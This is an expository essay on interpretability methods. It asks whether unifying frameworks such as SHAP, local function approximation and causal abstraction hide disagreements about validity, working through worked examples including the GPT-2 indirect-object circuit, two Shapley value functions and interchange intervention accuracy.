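# Whether unifying interpretability methods under shared frameworks hides disagreements about validity

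## What a shared framework is and what makes an interpretability result valid

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A language model converts text to numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and produces a score for every word that could come next. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have built dozens of methods to recover some of those rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sorts these methods by what they examine: inputs and outputs alone, the influence of each part of the input, the concepts a network represents, or the chains of cause and effect among its internal parts.

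Many interpretability methods share a mathematical structure. A unifying framework is a formalism that describes several methods as special cases, each with its own settings. For example, causal abstraction covers methods that compare interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm, and Patchscopes covers many methods that express a model's internal state in words. Such frameworks make a scattered field easier to learn, but they may also lead people to wrongly treat evidence for one method as evidence for others in the same framework.

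### Inside a transformer

GPT-2, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, which every layer updates. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. The vector that runs through all the layers at a position is the residual stream, and layers change it only by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

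$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the addition of the attention output. The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads, which work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a mix of information according to those weights. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score per vocabulary item. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

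Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of these contributions. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a particular head contributed, although the question has more than one reasonable answer.

The standard test case for validity is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The paper scored the model by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

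Wang and colleagues then proposed a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claimed carries out the task. Its 26 heads include some that detect that "John" occurs twice, others that turn attention away from "John", and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because a one-token answer is easy to score and the results can be compared with existing work on the circuit.

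### Observing, intervening and decoding

Researchers can observe the name mover heads by running the model and recording the numbers it computes, without changing anything. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of the sentence these heads place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. Probing is also a form of observation, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as grammatical number, from activations.

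Researchers can also intervene by changing an internal value and observing what changes downstream. An interchange intervention replaces an activation with the one the model computes on another input. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, a mean or an activation from another input. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path from the head to the logits. The logit difference dropped sharply when they did this for the name mover heads.

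Decoding turns an activation into words. The simplest decoding method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Barez and colleagues call it correlational, because it recovers information from an activation without testing whether the model uses that information. Wang and colleagues similarly applied the unembedding to what each name mover head would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

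Here the observations, interventions and decodings agree, which is a good part of why the name mover explanation is convincing, but they support different claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes refusal, then intervening there works under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. The paper also compares 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how much one reads into verbs like "encodes", and the paper describes the gaps as potential ones.

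For comparing methods, the validity that matters is how well a result supports the claim someone draws from it about the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces this idea to the testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who asked whether a measurement warrants the inferences people make from it. On that view, the validity of the attention weight of 0.59 depends on the claim it is used to support. The weight is good evidence about where the heads attend but rather weak evidence about what the output depends on. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the claims themselves should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

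### Three meanings of "unified"

Calling two methods unified may mean that they share a form, so that one formula yields both with different settings. It can also mean that they share a target quantity, or "estimand" in statistics, which is what a method measures rather than how it computes it. The most ambitious meaning is that they share evidence, so that whatever validates one validates the other.

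Thermometers show how far apart these are. Hang two identical mercury thermometers side by side and wrap the bulb of one in a wet cloth. Both convert the length $L$ of the mercury column into degrees by the same rule,

$$T = 100 \times \frac{L - L_0}{L_{100} - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ and $L_{100}$ are the lengths in melting ice and in boiling water. The dry instrument gives the temperature of the air. The wet one gives the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in that air. In fully humid air they agree; in drier air the wet bulb reads lower, and neither instrument is faulty. They have the same form and different target quantities.

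Three thermometers, this time without the cloth, are filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three are used to measure air temperature, and their makers have marked each one at the freezing and boiling points. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. When the mercury one reads 25, the water one reads 5. Although all three are meant to measure the same quantity, carefully checking the mercury thermometer at 50 degrees would give no reason to trust the water one.

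Both gaps occur in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scan study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish, treats every explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$\mathrm{error}(e) = \sum_{q} w(q)\, D\big(a(q),\, a_e(q)\big)$$

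Here $q$ is a question about the network, $w(q)$ is its share in a chosen mix of questions, $a(q)$ is the network's true answer, $a_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. Probe accuracy fits this formula, and so does interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and a proposed algorithm give the same output. But the questions for a probe concern activations as they occur, while those for interchange intervention accuracy concern what happens after an intervention, so high scores on the two measures show different things about the network.

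Two methods can share a target without sharing evidence, and edge attribution patching is a fair example. An edge is a connection between two components, and the method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the edge were patched. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed both the estimates and the exact effects in GPT-2 small. Across inputs, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation of about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the gradient estimate often exceeded its mean. Confidence in exact patching therefore does not transfer to the gradient estimate, even though the estimate exists only to approximate it.

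### Four sources of disagreement

Two methods that give different verdicts on the same model may be measuring different quantities. The name mover heads are an example. The patching experiment showed that they have a large direct effect on the logits. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the job. Both results are correct, since the first measures what the heads contribute when the model runs normally and the second measures what the model loses without them.

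Methods can also target the same quantity under different settings. Méloux and colleagues searched for the circuit that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, uses to complete a sentence with a year later than one already given. They kept the search method and changed two settings: how to combine scores across inputs, and whether to replace activations with a mean or with activations from another input. One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10. Their overlap was 0.086 (edges in both divided by edges in either), or three shared edges. Both circuits still matched the full model's answer on about 80% of inputs.

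The line between a setting and a target quantity is not sharp. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of noise they added to the input, which they describe as changing the experimental question. The wording of a claim probably helps distinguish the two. If researchers claim to have found "the circuit" for a task without mentioning the replacement, then the replacement is a setting, and a result that flips with it counts against the claim. But if they claim that certain components respond to small disturbances, the size of the disturbance is part of the target quantity.

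Estimation noise is more familiar. Any score is computed from a finite sample of inputs, often with an approximation, so a second run would give a somewhat different number. Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more in one sentence than in another. More data makes an average steadier, but it won't make two methods agree if they measure different things.

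The last source of disagreement is a test too weak to reject false explanations. Checking the thermometers at the freezing and boiling points is such a test, because all three liquids pass when the makers have set the marks at those points. The usual test in circuit work is faithfulness. The word generally means how closely an explanation matches what the model does internally, but for circuits it is a score of how well the circuit reproduces the model's output. The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads, which scored about as well even though it omits parts that the model demonstrably uses as backups.

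A harder test told the two circuits apart. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Both circuits passed the faithfulness test, but when sets were chosen at random or one functional group at a time, the gap stayed small for the 26-head circuit and grew large for the cut-down one. Wang and colleagues then searched for the most damaging sets, and the 26-head circuit failed too, with a gap of up to 3.09 against an original logit difference of 3.56.

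*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a related list of failures and treats non-identifiability as the deepest. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. A richer set of interventions can distinguish some of them. But when a network has redundant pathways, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

### Does a common language expose disagreement or cover it up?

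There is a good case that a shared framework exposes disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. It describes these methods through five choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which baseline input to compare with. Two methods that rank the features differently usually differ in one of these choices. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the question of which is correct mostly ill-posed, and treat the dispute as a modelling decision that a paper can report. Joshi and colleagues expect something similar from a shared causal vocabulary. They note that the words "circuit", "feature" and "mechanism" can each currently stand for different target quantities in different papers.

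A shared framework might instead hide disagreements, because it can only expose those that come from choices it represents. The rule for converting column length into degrees has no term for the wet cloth or the liquid, so two people could agree on every symbol in it and still not see why their readings differ. Shared terms carry a similar risk. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps matching the model as heads are knocked out of both. Barez and colleagues, who propose a unified evaluation framework because existing metrics are incompatible, use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. They measure it differently for circuits and for methods that reconstruct activations, and they say so openly. A reader who sees only two high completeness scores could still conclude that both methods had passed the same test.

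Researchers also interpret disagreement between methods differently. Sarpong and Commey would often attribute it to a choice of assumptions. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) draws on a tradition of scientific measurement in which systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures is evidence that the measurement has failed. The two positions are compatible, but only if someone first establishes whether the procedures were meant to measure the same quantity, and a shared formula does not establish that.

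## Feature attribution methods that share a formula and rank features differently

A feature attribution method gives each of a model's inputs a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the method might put most of the weight on income, some on age and almost none on postcode. Researchers brought many of these methods under one formula in 2017, so there is almost a decade of evidence about what a shared formula settles.

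### One class for six methods

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the idea that an explanation of a prediction is itself a small model. In the class they described, the small model is a sum:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is its attribution, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is absent. Six existing methods produce explanations of this form. LIME switches random sets of features off, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear regression to them. Causal abstraction also covers LIME as a special case. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input and on a reference input, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation matches DeepLIFT with the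 reference activations fixed at zero. The other three methods already used the Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the features are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

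where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. So one can add the features one at a time in every possible order, note the change when $i$ arrives, and take the average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in the class with three properties. Under local accuracy, the attributions and $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output. Under missingness, an absent feature gets zero. Under consistency, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution does not fall. LIME in its original form gave different numbers, so it had to violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to repair it: drop the penalty on complexity and weight each set of present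 features by

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The same regression then returns Shapley values. They called this method Kernel SHAP, and it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values. This is a real gain from unification, and it came from seeing that LIME's weights were a setting.

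They also asked crowd workers to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men score 5, 4 and 0, and the group earns its highest score in dollars, \$5. The Shapley split is \$3, \$2 and nothing, and people's answers matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT. But while it is clear what it means for a man not to take part, it is much less clear what it means for a loan applicant not to have an age.

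### Two Shapley values for one prediction

The uniqueness theorem takes the value function $v$ as given and doesn't help anyone choose it. Sarpong and Commey sketch the classic proof. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if every member of a certain group of players is present and 0 otherwise. The members of that group are interchangeable, so they share the value equally, and all other players get zero. Adding the weighted results determines every player's attribution under $v$.

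Someone has to choose it, because a model with two inputs will not run on one. The interventional value function fills in absent features with values from background data, whatever the present features happen to be. The conditional value function uses only cases that match the present features:

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

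where $x$ is the input to explain, $X$ is a random case from the data and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. In the data the two features are always equal and have mean 0, and both are 1 in the case at hand. The two functions differ in a single entry:

| Features present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
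| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If only $x_2$ is present, the interventional function draws $x_1$ at random and gets 0 on average. The conditional function averages over cases where $x_2 = 1$, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them, so it gets 1. With two features, the Shapley formula averages over the two orders in which they can be added. Under the interventional function, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). Both results are Shapley values with all three properties, and each is unique for its own value function.

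Lundberg and Lee's paper contains both versions. It defines SHAP values with conditional expectations and then, to make the calculation practical, assumes that the features are independent. Under that assumption, the two value functions are equal. In the example, however, the features are completely dependent, so software that relied on the assumption would return (1, 0), while the definition gives (0.5, 0.5).

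Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the many versions "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They objected particularly to versions that credit features the model never reads, as the conditional one does here with $x_2$. "Meaningless" is perhaps too strong, since the theorem does allow only one attribution once someone has fixed $v$. But it cannot show that SHAP is the one correct measure of importance. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the interventional one suits people who want to know what the model uses, the conditional one those who want to respect the correlations in the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against Shapley explanations outside narrow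 settings where they have a clear interpretation.

The choice of function is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy". Some authors now simply state their choice. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), for example, gives the interventional function at the start and lists the alternatives.

### What practitioners do when methods conflict

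The value function is one of several settings, and practitioners often run attribution methods that differ in all of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. By conflict they meant different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19), a different order among the top features (18) or a different order between two features of interest (16). All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They still expected the rankings to agree, which makes sense only if the methods are meant to estimate the same quantity.

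Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common among their top $k$:

$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Three stricter versions count a common feature only if both explanations also give it the same rank, the same sign, or the same rank and sign, respectively. The last two measures are the rank correlation over a chosen set of features and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

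They compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients. The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies the plain gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. The data covered criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features each), German loan applicants (twenty features each), news articles and photographs.

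The methods disagreed considerably. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Feature agreement looked better there, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so the score cannot fall below 0.6. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than a tenth of the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over pixels.

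In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and almost as many concerned which explanation matched intuition. One person preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad because of its axioms. Integrated Gradients does satisfy those axioms, but it could do so without measuring what that person wanted to know.

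Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used some metric of fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no answer, therefore comes from twelve of these fourteen people. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that they had overlooked a good procedure.

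One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), was to let developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. The agreement they get is a property of the new model, so it doesn't show which method was right about the old one.

### A second unification, built to explain the disagreement

Two members of Krishna's team took a different route. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods all fit a simple model $g$ to the real model $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input $x_0$:

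$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models (linear ones, for all eight methods), $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$. This framework is called local function approximation. The methods differ only in the disturbance and in what the linear model must match.

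| Method | Disturbance of the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | add Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | add Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Gradient | add Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scale the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | scale the whole input by a factor close to 1 | gradients |
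| LIME | switch features off, with exponential weights | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | switch features off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | single out one feature at a time | outputs |

DeepLIFT is absent because it does not fit this formula, although it does fit Lundberg and Lee's. Which methods are grouped together depends on the formula chosen, and this alone is a reason not to treat membership in a group as evidence for a method.

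Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement problem to the differences in the table. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the distance between the model and the nearest simple model. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation fails badly and building a neighbourhood around it. So it only makes sense to look for the best explanation within a specified neighbourhood.

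The account fits much of the earlier data. According to the table, SmoothGrad should approach the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients should approach Gradient × Input as its range of factors narrows. Krishna and colleagues had found that the methods within each of these pairs consistently agreed on data about defendants and loan applicants, while methods from different pairs disagreed. On news text the division was less clear, because the gradient methods mostly correlated with one another.

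Han and colleagues then tested explanations of a neural network that predicts life expectancy by changing the features each method had ranked lowest. If an explanation is good, the prediction should barely change. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Someone who ran only one of these tests would therefore not see that the best methods depend on the choice of test.

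The no-free-lunch theorem does not cover every disagreement. It does not apply when the model is itself linear, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero, yet the methods can still rank features differently. Take $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, (2, 0.5), and rank $x_1$ first. The methods that scale the input or switch features off return weight times value, which is (2, 5) with a baseline of zero, and rank $x_2$ first. The model is transparent, and both answers are correct because the first gives the change in output per unit of each feature and the second gives each feature's contribution to the total of 7.

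Han and colleagues trace the split to whether the loss gives the simple model the perturbed input or only the perturbation. They then check whether each method recovers the weights, and on that basis recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient for continuous data, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. That recommendation goes beyond the unification. A person who wants to know where the 7 came from needs (2, 5), and relying on the check would lead them away from that answer.

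### Two proposals from 2026

Sarpong and Commey want researchers to rule out differences in settings before they report a conflict. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and use the same features. A word and a fragment of a word are different features.
2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
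4. Call the methods in substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

The two Shapley values for $f = x_1$ pass the first step but not the second. The same is true of another of their examples, $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes along the second path. To make such checks possible, they propose that papers report ten items, including the exact output, the baseline, the value function, the sampling budget and the known failure modes.

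The other proposal concerns claims about models that rest on a single method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and tested whether the highlighted regions changed during fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. The score is the overlap between the regions highlighted at the two stages, where 1 means no change.

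| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps, but they rank different networks as having the most stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stable explanations should either rest on several methods or be explicitly restricted to one, and they want regulatory submissions to name the method. This seems right as a reporting rule, but the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests because they tested only two methods. ResNet50V2 also came last under both, so part of the ranking may well reflect the networks rather than the choice of method.

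### Testing the view that the methods just measure different things

This suggests that disagreement between feature attribution methods is not necessarily a problem. If two methods have different target quantities, there is no reason to expect them to agree. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model.

The principle goes too far, because the gap between the interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the model as well as the settings. If the two features are still always equal but the model is $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ instead of $f = x_1$, both methods give attributions of (0.5, 0.5). The settings are the same as before, but the methods now agree because the new model relies on both features equally. Given the data, the gap in this case therefore indicates whether the model relies more on one of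 two interchangeable inputs.

The two models also give the same output on every input that occurs, yet their interventional attributions differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied this situation at scale by keeping SHAP fixed and changing the model. In 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, 35.4% of the pairs of models with matching predictions had attributions with a rank correlation below 0.5. Attributions tended to agree between two tree-based models, but agreed much less between a tree-based model and a linear one. In one case, two models both rated a defendant as high risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in one model's attributions and age in the other's. These results don't count against SHAP, because matching predictions here means only the same yes-or-no label. The models can still compute different functions, and a method that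 is faithful to the model should reflect the difference. But this means that attributions from different models shouldn't be expected to agree when the question is about the defendant rather than a particular model.

A more serious worry is that the relaxed view could excuse any failure, since every method computes something and a failed method could be said to target a different quantity. Sarpong and Commey recount that guided backpropagation, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards, produces heatmaps that fail a randomization check. In this check, researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes substantially. The heatmaps are therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned, whatever they measure. The relaxed view is safe only for methods that have a stated target and whose output demonstrably depends on the trained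 model.

Faithfulness metrics do not settle the remaining cases, because they can also rank the same explanations differently. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four explanations of one film review. One metric keeps only the words an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence drops. It ranks LIME last. Another counts how many of those words must be deleted before the prediction flips, and it ranks LIME first. The paper then compares metrics by how reliably they rank real explanations above random scores. A metric can do well on this test and still be unable to distinguish between two serious methods.

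An attribution supports only limited conclusions, even when all its settings are on record. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that a single explanation of a single prediction gives no information about a complex decision function without added assumptions, for instance that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The four-step protocol can establish that two methods measure the same thing, but these assumptions need separate evidence. Papers on newer frameworks state this kind of limit openly. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, maps attribution, counterfactual and language-model explanations onto one common procedure, and notes that fitting an explanation into the scheme does not establish that it is faithful.

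## Causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability methods

Feature attribution methods relate a model's inputs to its output, and most of them give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Mechanistic interpretability tries to tell such networks apart by finding the steps between input and output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) proposed a common language for this work in *Causal Abstraction*. They count an algorithm as a faithful account of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects, and they describe more than ten existing methods as ways of checking all or part of this condition.

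### One intervention that matches and one that fails

An explanatory post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The fact that it always gets the right total does not settle this. Both of the following networks add perfectly:

| | First hidden neuron $h_1$ | Second hidden neuron $h_2$ | Output |
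|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $a + b$ | $c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| Network B | $a$ | $b + c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |

Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. The algorithm has the variables $a$, $b$, $c$, $S$ and the total $T$, with the rules $S = a + b$ and $T = S + c$. In the network, every neuron is a variable and the weights determine the rules.

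An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything downstream changes accordingly. On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm computes $S = 4$ and $T = 9$. Setting $S$ to 9 changes $T$ to 14 and leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$ unchanged.

An alignment connects the two models by giving each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons and an alignment map, which translates the values of those neurons into a value of the variable. Neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover set. The hypothesis here is that $h_1$ stands for $S$ and $h_2$ is left over.

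The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then carries it out on the algorithm:

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ stands for the values of all the neurons under intervention $i$, and $\tau$ translates them into values of the algorithm's variables. The function $\omega$ translates the intervention, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ stands for the algorithm's values under the translated intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation.

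It remains to decide which values to give $h_1$. An interchange intervention takes them from another run of the same network. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input whose run one changes is the base. With (4, 5, 6) as the source and (1, 3, 5) as the base, the results are:

| | Algorithm, swapping $S$ | Network A, swapping $h_1$ | Network B, swapping $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
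| Value on the source | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Total on the base before the swap | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total on the base after the swap | 14 | 14 | 12 |

Only Network A matches the algorithm. No alignment map could have worked for Network B, because the value of its $h_1$ does not determine $S$. For example, $h_1$ is 1 on both (1, 3, 5) and (1, 7, 5), but $S$ is 4 on the first and 8 on the second. Geiger and colleagues note that in such a case the abstraction fails for that alignment.

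Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution from which the interventions come. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are digits from 0 to 9 and all pairs of inputs are equally likely. Network A then has an IIA of 1 and Network B an IIA of 0.1, because swapping $h_1$ in Network B brings over the source's $a$ but keeps the base's $b$. The result is right only when the two inputs happen to have the same $b$. If the source and the base are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy and Network B scores 1 as well.

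Researchers can check every intervention only in small cases, and for a language model they have to rely on a sample. The main worked example in *Causal Abstraction* is a network that takes two pairs of shapes and determines whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and an intervention that takes values from two sources involves three inputs, so there are 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues built this network by hand and supply code to verify that the equation holds for all of them.

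### What each method keeps and loses in translation

The abstract of the journal version (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods that the framework unifies: activation patching, path patching, causal mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, causal tracing (which adds noise to activations), circuit analysis, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders, differential binary masking (which learns which features to swap), distributed alignment search and steering. Some fit the framework almost perfectly, while others lose something their users care about.

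Activation patching fits causal abstraction most directly. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, although other researchers also call ablations and arbitrary changes to an activation "activation patches". Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to isolate the direct effect of the name mover heads, nests interchange interventions so that one computes the value that the next one inserts.

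The framework keeps the patching operation and adds a prediction. A researcher who patches $h_1$ without a hypothesis will see the total move from 9 to 14 in Network A and to 12 in Network B, and can conclude that $h_1$ matters in both. The researcher needs the algorithm's answer of 14 to see that $h_1$ does not hold $a + b$ in Network B. However, IIA discards the size of the effect, because it counts outputs of 12 and 1,000 as equally wrong.

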